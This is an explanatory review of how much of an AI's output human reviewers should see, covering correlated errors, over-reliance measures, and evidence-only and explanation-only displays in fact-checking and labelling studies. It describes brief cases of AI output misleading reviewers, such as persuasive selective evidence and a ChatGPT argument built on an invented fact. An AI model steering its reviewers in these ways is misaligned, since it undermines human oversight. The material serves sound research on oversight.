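# Partial and conditional disclosure of AI outputs to human reviewers

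## What a reviewer can be shown and how independence is measured

In many kinds of work, a person now reviews cases that an AI has also judged. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram that software has already scored, or a rater decides whether a chatbot was honest in a conversation that a second model has also graded. Whoever designs the review has to choose how much of the AI's output to show the reviewer.

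Partial and conditional disclosure fall between showing a reviewer all of an AI's output and showing none of it. Under partial disclosure, the reviewer sees some components of the output but not others, for instance the passages the AI found but not the conclusion it drew from them. Under conditional disclosure, the reviewer sees AI output only in cases selected by a stated rule, such as when the AI's confidence is low.

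These designs exist because seeing the AI's answer can correct a reviewer who would have been wrong alone, but it can also mislead one who would otherwise have been right. A good AI is usually right, so the harm occurs in a small share of cases, and an average over all cases can easily miss it.

### Components, cases and timing

Software that reads a mammogram might mark a region of the film and report its size and density. This is evidence, material that bears on the case without stating a conclusion. The software might add an explanation, its own account of why it reached its answer, such as that an irregular edge is typical of a malignant growth. The verdict is the answer itself, such as "recall this patient". The software might also attach a confidence score of 80%, a stated or computed probability that the verdict is right. The score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that verdicts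 with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

In practice, showing a reviewer one component of an AI's output often reveals something about the others. An explanation usually reveals the verdict. If the AI cites an irregular edge, for example, the reviewer can infer that it found the case suspicious. Evidence reveals less, but the AI selected it, and the selection can favor one answer. Even a confidence score on its own can indicate that the case is hard. A designer can also make the verdict less clear by listing several candidate answers without choosing among them. Still, it is often technically easy to remove the components one at a time. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) split a fact-checking assistant's output into search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence.

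The other choice is when the reviewer sees the disclosed material. A rule can select cases for disclosure based on the AI's confidence, a prediction that this reviewer will benefit, the reviewer's request, or a disagreement between the AI's and the reviewer's judgments. It can also set the moment of disclosure within a case. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual labelling project, annotators made their own judgment before seeing the model's output. Disclosing the output late keeps it from influencing the reviewer's first judgment and leaves a record of that judgment, but the output can still influence the final one.

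The two choices can be combined in any way. For example, a hospital could show only the marked region, and only on scans where the software is unsure. The options range from full disclosure, where the reviewer sees every component on every case from the start, to full blinding, where the reviewer never sees the software's output and someone compares the two judgments afterwards.

### Why correlated errors weaken a second check

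The case for hiding useful information from a reviewer comes from reliability engineering, where a second component is valuable to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the first. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this idea to people reading X-ray films for cancer with a computer aid. They modelled reader and machine as one system and focused on how strongly their failures were correlated.

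The arithmetic is short. Let p_a be the share of cases on which the AI errs and p_h the share on which the human reviewer errs. Let ρ be the correlation between the two kinds of error, counting each judge as 1 on a case where it is wrong and 0 where it is right. Then:

P(both wrong) = p_h·p_a + ρ·√(p_h(1−p_h)·p_a(1−p_a))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the covariance of the errors, the extra overlap because the reviewer and the AI tend to err together. Independence here is the degree to which the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and it is complete when ρ is zero.

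Suppose the AI errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err on a fraction 0.10 × 0.20 + ρ√(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.02 + 0.12ρ of cases. That is 2% at ρ = 0 and 8% at ρ = 0.5, although their individual error rates haven't changed.

| Out of 1,000 cases | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 780 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 180 | 120 |
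| Only the AI wrong | 80 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 |

The third row holds the AI errors that this reviewer can catch. It falls from 80 in 100 to 20 in 100. Meanwhile, if the verdicts are simple yes-or-no answers, the two judges agree on 860 cases instead of 740. A manager who tracked agreement would see an improvement. (With these error rates ρ cannot rise above about 0.67, the point at which the reviewer misses every one of the AI's mistakes.)

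In practice, human and AI errors partly overlap. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports human and AI judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Panels of three raters who saw no AI output were right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of items, but both were wrong on 22%. On 12.7% of items, the panels were right and the model was wrong.

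The same data give some reason to want a human as the second judge. On the held-out items, correctness correlated at 0.41 between human panels and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The human panels were less accurate overall than either model, yet they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for data labelling, similarly cautions that shared model families, training data and prompts can lead AI judges to make the same mistakes, so ten judges may provide far less evidence than ten independent opinions would.

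The room for human correction varies a good deal with the task and the people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of test items and unassisted people on 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. None of the models in these two studies was its maker's strongest, so it is unclear how well the figures carry over to better ones.

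### Shared mistakes without any contact

The raters never saw the AI's answers, so its influence can't explain the correlation of 0.41. Software engineers saw the same pattern decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson found programming teams working separately still made correlated mistakes, and that Eckhardt and Lee used a model to trace these to inputs that are hard for everyone.

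A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 80% of cases are easy and 20% are hard. The AI errs on 2.5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones, while the reviewer errs on 10% and 60%. Within each group, their errors are independent. The overall error rates are still 10% for the AI and 20% for the reviewer, but they now err together on 5% of cases, nearly all of them hard, which gives ρ = 0.25. The reviewer therefore errs on half of the cases the AI gets wrong, even without seeing any AI output.

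Full blinding therefore removes the AI's influence on the reviewer but leaves any overlap that the cases themselves create, so independence is still imperfect. Blinded review would be pointless if people and models were bound to share most of their blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that they are not, because they learn by different processes, from different data and toward different objectives. It cites small image alterations that reliably defeat trained classifiers but mislead human observers only under severe time limits, and then much less. The gap between 0.41 and 0.60 fits that argument, though it comes from one set of tasks.

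### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Its raw rate is the share of cases the AI gets wrong in which the reviewer ends up with the same wrong verdict. Under-reliance means departing from the AI when it is right, and its rate is the share of cases the AI gets right in which the reviewer does so. Both terms describe behavior, so *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates over-reliance from trust. A person may distrust a tool and still go along with it to save time.

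The raw rate of over-reliance is seriously flawed because it includes errors the reviewer would have made without the AI. Suppose the reviewer in the hard-case example gets access to the AI's verdicts and is now wrong on 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong. The same reviewer working alone would have been wrong on 50% of them, so the AI's influence accounts for only 30 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues make the general point that we cannot tell from agreement whether a reviewer relied on the AI or happened to reach the same judgment.

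The better test needs an unassisted baseline, that is, the performance of comparable reviewers on the same cases without any AI output:

Added over-reliance = P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong, assisted) − P(reviewer wrong | AI wrong, unassisted)

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance by this comparison. When a question has more than two possible answers, the measure also counts reviewers who make their own mistakes instead of copying the AI's. That is probably useful for judging a disclosure design, because an error goes uncaught in both cases.

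Researchers more often use a different approach. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then answer again. This allows several measures:

- The switch fraction is the share of decisions on which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. It ignores whether the change was for the better.
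- Relative AI reliance looks at cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right, and counts how often the person moved to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance looks at cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong, and counts how often the person held firm.

The last two measures are clean because they exclude every case on which the person and the AI agreed from the start. But they require an answer from the reviewer before the AI's output is shown. A design that shows output from the beginning doesn't collect one, and making people commit first may change how they treat the advice. Both measures also require a visible verdict, since a reviewer who has seen only evidence has no AI answer to switch to. Comparing reviewers' accuracy with and without assistance on cases the AI gets wrong works for every design, because the researcher knows the AI's verdict even when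 the reviewer does not.

The test also has limits. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong verdict can rest on good evidence, so "AI-wrong" does not mean that everything the reviewer saw was misleading. The test also assumes a single answer that can be marked right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a long reply from a language model may be partly right, and that people may accept one claim in it and reject another, or absorb its framing over many turns of conversation.

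The unassisted baseline also needs care. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven responses per question in the unassisted group and about three in the assisted groups. Larger panels vote more accurately, so the imbalance made the unassisted group look stronger than it was and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. On another dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of formatting, but almost none from one of the assisted groups. They found and fixed both problems, but similar errors in other studies would be hard for readers to detect.

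### Better answers, fewer catches

Help can make a reviewer more accurate but less independent. In the hard-case example, the reviewer alone makes 200 errors in 1,000 cases, 50 where the AI is wrong and 150 where it is right. Suppose that seeing the AI's verdict reduces the reviewer's errors to 70 where the AI is right but increases them to 80 where it is wrong. Total errors fall to 150, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. But the reviewer now catches 20 of the AI's 100 mistakes, down from 50, and ρ rises from 0.25 to about 0.6.

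Something similar happened when Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help for raters. One showed them up to three candidate answers with short rationales. The other broke each question into subtasks, many with the model's answers already filled in. Overall accuracy changed little with candidate answers, from 62.5% to 61.7%, and rose to 64.5% with subtasks. On items the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items the model got right, it rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks.

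Raters with candidate answers failed on 79.4% of the items Sonnet got wrong, but raters without them failed on 63.3%. The raw rate would therefore have greatly overstated the effect of showing the answers, since the difference is only about 16 points. That difference is not a clean causal estimate either, because the researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The drop in accuracy did appear with both kinds of help and two different models, which makes it harder to dismiss.

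Xu and colleagues found a milder pattern on items where their model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing both answers did no measurable harm, but it did little to help people catch the model's errors.

The right measure depends on the reviewer's job. If the reviewer's answer becomes the final answer and all errors are about equally serious, average accuracy is the right target, and some loss of independence may be acceptable. If the reviewer is there as a safeguard, accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong matters much more. Some errors also tend to be more serious than others. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted panels correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed household plans that a robot ought to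 refuse. With the two kinds of help, that figure fell to 81.2% and 84.9%, while accuracy on safe plans improved.

Independence helps only if someone or something can work out which is right when the reviewer and the AI disagree. Shi and colleagues tested ways of choosing between the two answers across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and human-model pairing. Even with the best-performing rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below always using whichever source was better overall.

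### Anchoring and automation bias

Psychologists describe two ways that seeing an AI's answer can influence a reviewer. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information received, accurate or not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to adopt a wrong output, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

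Weight of advice is a standard measure of how far advice moves a person's numerical judgment. It equals (F − I)/(A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts make this kind of estimate on 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction in view. Performance improved overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct assessments at a rate of about 7%. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence and made the errors from these reversals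 larger, but it did not make the reversals more frequent. No group did the second reading without AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings made two weeks apart.

Moving toward the AI's answer can be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues note that giving advice a weight of about one half is generally rational when it is well meant and independent of one's own first estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way toward it. The harm comes from giving good and bad advice the same weight, and the effort needed to correct bad advice seems to be a large part of the reason people do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted labelling task, in which people were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Participants with a more favourable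 view of AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

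## Showing evidence without the AI's verdict

If seeing an AI's answer sways reviewers, a designer can hide the answer and show only the evidence the AI found. The reviewer then gets help with the search but still has to reach a conclusion. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this design with a fact-checking assistant. Showing only the evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. This is promising, but the benefit disappeared when more practised raters did the task, and the data can't rule out moderate harm.

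### Cutting down a fact-checker's output

The assistant is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It takes one sentence from a chatbot's reply and works through five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It picks out the most relevant quotations from the search results.
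4. It explains how the quotations bear on each claim and gives each claim a verdict.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is.

In one example, about strawberries as a source of vitamin C, the assistant finds two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they supply a significant part of a person's daily need. It then lists three quotations. The first puts the vitamin C in fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 mg per 100 g, the second puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg, and the third gives 58.8 mg per 100 g. In its explanation, the assistant compares 58.8 with 40 and concludes that strawberries are a good source. The verdict is "accurate", with 95% confidence.

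The output always has the same sections, so the researchers could remove them one by one. Removing the confidence score, the verdicts and the reasoning leaves the three quotations with their links, plus a list of the searches and their results. Also removing the quotations leaves only the search results.

A reviewer who sees only the quotations has to compare the numbers, and may notice something the explanation leaves out. By the first source's figures, for example, 100 g of strawberries could supply as little as an eighth of the daily need. But reviewers can often work out the AI's verdict even when it is removed. Here, anyone who reads the second and third quotations can guess it.

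The raters could also search the web. They were warned that the quotations, though genuine, might be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

### Which sentences went to people

The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. The raters in the experiments were crowdworkers who had not been selected for fact-checking skill. Without AI help, they were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, so having the raters check every sentence on their own would have given worse results than using the AI alone.

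Jain and colleagues therefore used confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's verdict where its confidence was high and sending the other sentences to people. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The confidence score was the share of those remaining runs that agreed with the majority. They accepted verdicts with a score above 0.62, which left 280 sentences for people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human votes for those 280 sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

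This kind of routing keeps many errors from reviewers. The reported figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 110 of those were among the 280 that people saw. The other 125 or so were confident mistakes that no one reviewed, so no choice of display could have helped reviewers catch them.

The team also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which tends to overstate the result. A range of other thresholds also worked, so the gain probably doesn't depend on that exact number. But it may not carry over to other tasks. Xu and colleagues, a team with the same lead researcher, later tried routing on questions about knowledge, long documents and deception, and chose their thresholds on separate data. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Their model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so low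 confidence did little to identify its errors.

### Nine kinds of help

In the next round, Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of raters, averaging 72 people each. One group had no assistance, and the other nine each saw a different display, ranging from search results alone to the complete output. In the debate display, raters saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

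The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two-sided debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

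(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row. The 71.3% in the first row is the accuracy of individual raters where the AI was right, and it matches the majority-vote figure for the earlier round only by coincidence.)

Only quotations with search results raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Explanations with verdicts helped more where the AI was right, bringing raters to 86% accuracy, or 84% with a confidence score added. But they also lowered accuracy the most where the AI was wrong, from 61.5% to about 45%, which is an added over-reliance of about 16 percentage points. These gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the overall average of 69.8% against 67.3% hides both.

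Search results alone made no clear difference. This suggests that the evidence display was useful because the AI had picked out quotations, although the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. Every form of help made raters slower than they were without it, and those given only search results took the longest.

The debate result is harder to interpret. Raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing from it when it was right. They may have ignored the debate display, which had twice as much text as the next longest one. The team had also not trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this is a weak test of debate as a method.

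### How strong is the evidence for "no harm"?

The most attractive claim about the evidence display is that it helps when the AI is right and doesn't hurt when the AI is wrong. The second half of that claim is based on a comparison of 64.0% with 61.5% across about 110 sentences. The difference slightly favored the display but was not significant, so the result does not rule out harm.

Jain and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.18 in log-odds for other displays on the same sentences, which is about 4 percentage points at this level of accuracy. If the evidence display had a similar standard error, a 95% interval for its effect would run from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. A 6-point loss would be much smaller than the loss from the full output, but it could still matter in a safety check.

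Even that interval is probably too narrow for applying the result to new material. The statistical model allowed for differences between raters, but not for the possibility that evidence helps on some sentences and misleads on others. With only 110 sentences, a few unusual ones could change the result.

To show that a display is harmless, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a loss they could tolerate, then collect enough data to rule it out. If the true effect were zero, the usual 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 5 points would require four to five times as many ratings. Ruling out a loss of 3 points would require about twelve times as many, ideally on many more sentences.

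The benefit is also less certain than it looks. The p-value was 0.023 for the overall gain and 0.009 for the gain where the AI was right. Because the study compared nine displays against one baseline, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.006, so both gains need a repeat study. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two kinds of display. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw quotations were right 64% of the time and raters who saw the full explanation and verdict were right about 45% of the time, which is a large gap for two groups judging the same sentences.

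### Practice and pay

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the team ran the evidence display again and opened it to everyone in their rater pool. The majority votes were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave the study's highest overall accuracy, 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unassisted raters.

The evidence may not account for the whole 2-point gain, because the 89.3% came from an earlier round and many people in the later one had already practised the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice could partly explain the high accuracy.

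A further wave of experiments made a fairer comparison, because raters with and without assistance worked during the same period and came from the same pool, which was now more experienced. Unassisted accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, slightly above what earlier raters achieved with evidence. Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the complete output with its confidence score reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

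| Final accuracy on all 1,918 sentences, practised raters | |
|---|---|
| Routing, no assistance | 90.3% |
| Routing, search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Routing, complete output | 88.9% |

One plausible reason is that practised raters had learned to find good sources themselves, so the assistant's quotations added little. The wave doesn't establish this, because people chose whether to return, and those who did may already have been better at the task. Still, a design that helps newcomers may be useless to the experienced staff who do most of the reviewing in a real organisation.

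Pay had a similar effect. In a side study, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Without assistance, these raters were right on 67.1% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for raters without the bonus. Showing them evidence raised their overall accuracy from 68.9% to 72.4%, but this gain was no longer statistically significant. Even with the bonus, seeing the full output made raters significantly less accurate where the AI was wrong.

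### Passages against explanations

Two other experiments compared quoted passages with written explanations. The earlier one, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. It split 80 participants into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, including its verdict. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, called a contrastive explanation. The fifth saw both the paragraphs and the ordinary explanation.

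On average, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with explanations, compared with 59% with neither. They took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. Accuracy with passages and explanations differed only when the researchers separated the claims ChatGPT got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
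|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

This is close to the pattern Jain and colleagues later found with different material and a better model. The explanation brought the largest gain where the AI was right but a large loss where it was wrong, while passages brought a smaller gain and no visible loss. The last row shows the results when people had both, as they would if someone added sources to an ordinary AI answer to fix the problem. On ChatGPT's mistakes, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had only the passages, even though they spent slightly longer on each claim.

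Showing people arguments for both sides removed the over-reliance but also much of the benefit. ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false claim, sometimes by making up a fact. For example, it argued that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by stating that he did, when he actually ranked fifth. The arguments also sometimes revealed the model's verdict. In about 27% of the reasons people gave for their answers, they said that both arguments had reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other side, and people used the agreement to decide on their answer.

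Each group had only 16 people, so the standard error on the difference between 54% and 49% is about 9 points. Si and colleagues therefore can't show that passages are harmless, and neither can the Google study.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, ran a larger test in which 162 participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. Participants marked each of 15 answers as correct or incorrect, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the AI's answer, so the experiment did not test the effect of hiding it. It compared what to show beside the answer: one group could open the full article, another saw three paragraphs from it, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

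Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but acceptance rates did. People accepted 71.5% of the AI's answers with the article, 64.7% with paragraphs and 86.5% with explanations. Because the share of wrong answers is known, we can use each group's acceptance rate and overall accuracy to calculate how often it accepted right and wrong answers.

| What people could consult | Seconds per judgment | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
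|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | about 91% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | about 84% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | about 98% | about 41% |

People shown explanations missed more than half of the errors. People shown paragraphs caught the most, but they also rejected more correct answers than people shown the article did. So the paragraphs seem to have made people more suspicious in general, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That could still be worthwhile where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

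The explanation group faced an especially hard test. The researchers told its members that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct and explain its verdict. In fact, the same model wrote both the answers and the explanations, and the researchers had prompted it to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. A system that actually checked the answers would probably mislead people less often.

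Explanations may do less damage when the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, with two source documents they could open on the same screen. Some people also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. When the AI was wrong, people used its prediction 35.5% of the time without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant. But explanations did reduce reading. Without one, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% with one.

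Every participant in that experiment could open the documents, so it can't show how much the evidence itself helped. Warren and colleagues also changed the task after an early trial in which people read the documents closely and paid little attention to the AI. In the final version, participants had five minutes per claim and decided whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. The behaviour in the early trial may be more encouraging for a designer who wants independent judgment, although only three people had taken part by then.

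### The AI still chooses the evidence

When its verdict is hidden, the AI can still influence the reviewer by selecting what they read. Each quotation may be genuine while the selection favours one answer. The assistant's software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, which prevents invented quotations but not selective quotation.

Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, measured how much the choice of evidence alone can sway people's answers. They took reading-comprehension questions from exams and assigned a program to each possible answer. Each program searched the passage for the sentence that would most convince a question-answering model of the program's assigned answer, whether or not that answer was right. People then saw the question, the possible answers and that one sentence,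 but not the passage.

People chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time when they saw no sentence, and 31.1% of the time when they saw a true sentence, selected by the most effective program and copied word for word. Sentences that human annotators had picked for the same purpose had almost the same effect, at 30.4%. Selection raised the rate more when the assigned answer was right, from 52.5% to 74.6%.

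The danger from an ordinary assistant is smaller than this experiment suggests. The programs were built to persuade, and readers had no other information. A fact-checker that looks for material on both sides is built for a different purpose, and the raters in the Google study could run their own searches. But that study's quotations were not neutral. Jain and colleagues had 50 runs to choose from for each sentence. Of the runs that reached the majority verdict, they displayed the one that a model trained on human preferences scored highest. The quotations in the evidence display therefore came from a run that had reached the AI's verdict, and where that verdict was wrong, they may well have favored the wrong answer.

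One-sided evidence can also mislead people when they have more to read. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 people whether ten medical treatments work. For each treatment, participants either answered without help or saw a page of ten search results assembled by the researchers. No page gave an overall verdict. People were right 43% of the time without search results. Accuracy rose to 65% when eight of the ten results were correct and fell to 23% when eight were incorrect.

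That 20-point drop is at least as large as the damage from verdicts and explanations in the fact-checking studies, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. It happened even though every page included two correct results among mostly incorrect ones. People who said they knew more about a treatment were less affected. The proportions were realistic, since earlier research on a major search engine had found that about 81% of the top results for such questions described the treatment as helpful.

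Missing evidence is a more ordinary problem than biased evidence, and it affects both the reviewer and the AI. In the study by Si and colleagues, the ten Wikipedia passages contained everything needed to check a claim in 81.5% of cases. ChatGPT's explanations were right 80.4% of the time in those cases, but only 67.6% in the others. People's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing, sometimes by a lot, in every group except the one that saw no AI material. That exception makes it unlikely that the drop occurred only because those claims were harder.

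Hiding the AI's verdict removes one cause of correlated errors, but giving the reviewer the same sources can create another. A reviewer who reads only what the AI read will tend to err on the same cases, even without knowing its answer.

### Making the selection less one-sided

The simplest safeguard is to let reviewers see more than the evidence the AI selected. The Google assistant listed all of its searches and results next to the quotations, so a careful rater could look for what it had left out. Access to the full source may matter most for complicated answers. When Irons and colleagues looked separately at answers that were lists or summaries, people given the whole article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given three paragraphs, but not significantly so.

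Access to evidence only helps if people use it, and they often don't follow links. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 10% to 28% of people clicked on the sources an AI gave. In their own experiment, which showed the documents on the same screen, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) compared ways of searching for answers to health questions. Its participants visited few pages, probably because they could get a yes or no from the search snippets. A quotation that states the answer outright may work much like a verdict.

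It also helps to say where the evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues left out source names so that participants' opinions of the sources wouldn't affect the results. Participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, and some treated statistics as a sign of reliability. An AI that tends to select passages with numbers could therefore seem more reliable than it is.

Another remedy is to collect evidence for every possible answer. Perez and colleagues found that when a separate program selected evidence for each answer, people could answer questions accurately from about 20% of the passage. Because every answer gets this support, it is harder for one to look right only because evidence was selected in its favor. Later designs list evidence for and against each hypothesis, although any weights they attach to the evidence can also mislead. Balance is a disadvantage when the AI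 is right, as the two-sided arguments in both fact-checking studies suggest. It can also make a weak answer look like a serious alternative.

A designer can also have a separate search system select the evidence, instead of the AI that gives the verdict. Si and colleagues effectively did this, since a retrieval program chose the Wikipedia passages before ChatGPT saw them. But ChatGPT relied on the same passages as the human reviewers, so both lacked any evidence the program had missed. For real separation, the reviewer's search would have to draw on different sources, or at least work without the AI's results.

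The search query also affects which evidence the reviewer sees. Irons and colleagues found their paragraphs with a standard keyword method and no language model, but they included the AI's answer in each query, which favours text that resembles the answer. In a short article, this may help to expose an error. If the AI has named the wrong country, for example, the search will find nothing that supports it. On the open web, where almost any claim has some support, the same query could return pages that repeat the mistake. Searching with the question alone would avoid this.

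None of these experiments compared evidence chosen by the AI with evidence from an independent search on the same cases. Such a comparison would show how much of the AI's remaining influence comes from its choice of evidence, provided it included enough cases where the AI is wrong.

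## Showing the AI's explanation but hiding its verdict

Unlike a quotation or a measurement, an explanation gives reasons for a particular answer, so a reviewer can often work out the AI's verdict even when it is hidden. Designers hope that working it out will make reviewers think. In the best-known experiment, people learned more this way, but the AI never made a mistake. A later team used an AI that sometimes made mistakes, and explanations without a verdict seem to have led some people to adopt more of its errors.

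### How explanations give the verdict away

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, meaning written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple text classifier, right on 86% of the reviews, highlighted the ten words in each review that mattered most to its prediction. Some participants saw words typical of fake reviews in red and words typical of genuine ones in green. One review of a Chicago hotel had seven red words, including "Chicago" and "my", and three green ones, so a reader could easily guess that the classifier had called it fake. Other participants saw all ten words in blue, which didn't show whether each word was typical of fake or genuine reviews.

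After some training, people were right about 60% of the time without highlights. Blue highlights, which hid the verdict, made no significant difference. Red and green highlights, which more or less revealed it, raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the verdict itself brought no further significant gain. Guessing the verdict may not account for the whole improvement, because the colours also show which words are suspicious. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) describes an earlier experiment on the same task that deliberately left out which verdict each word supported and found only a slight benefit. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) reports small, non-significant effects from showing explanations of an image classifier without its predictions.

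Written explanations can be even more revealing. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) say that an explanation "leaks" when an observer can name the answer from it without seeing the question. In one example, the question is whether marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to passing out, death or exhaustion, and the explanation "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaks the answer. Using a language model as the observer, they estimated that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on a set of common-sense questions and about 97% of the time on a test of how two sentences relate. These are easy tasks with few possible answers, so the figures may be lower for something like a medical report.

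A reviewer also has the case to go on, and can infer more than an observer who sees only the explanation. The relevant quantity for a design that hides the verdict is therefore:

Verdict revealed = P(reviewer names the AI's verdict | case and explanation) − P(reviewer names the AI's verdict | case alone)

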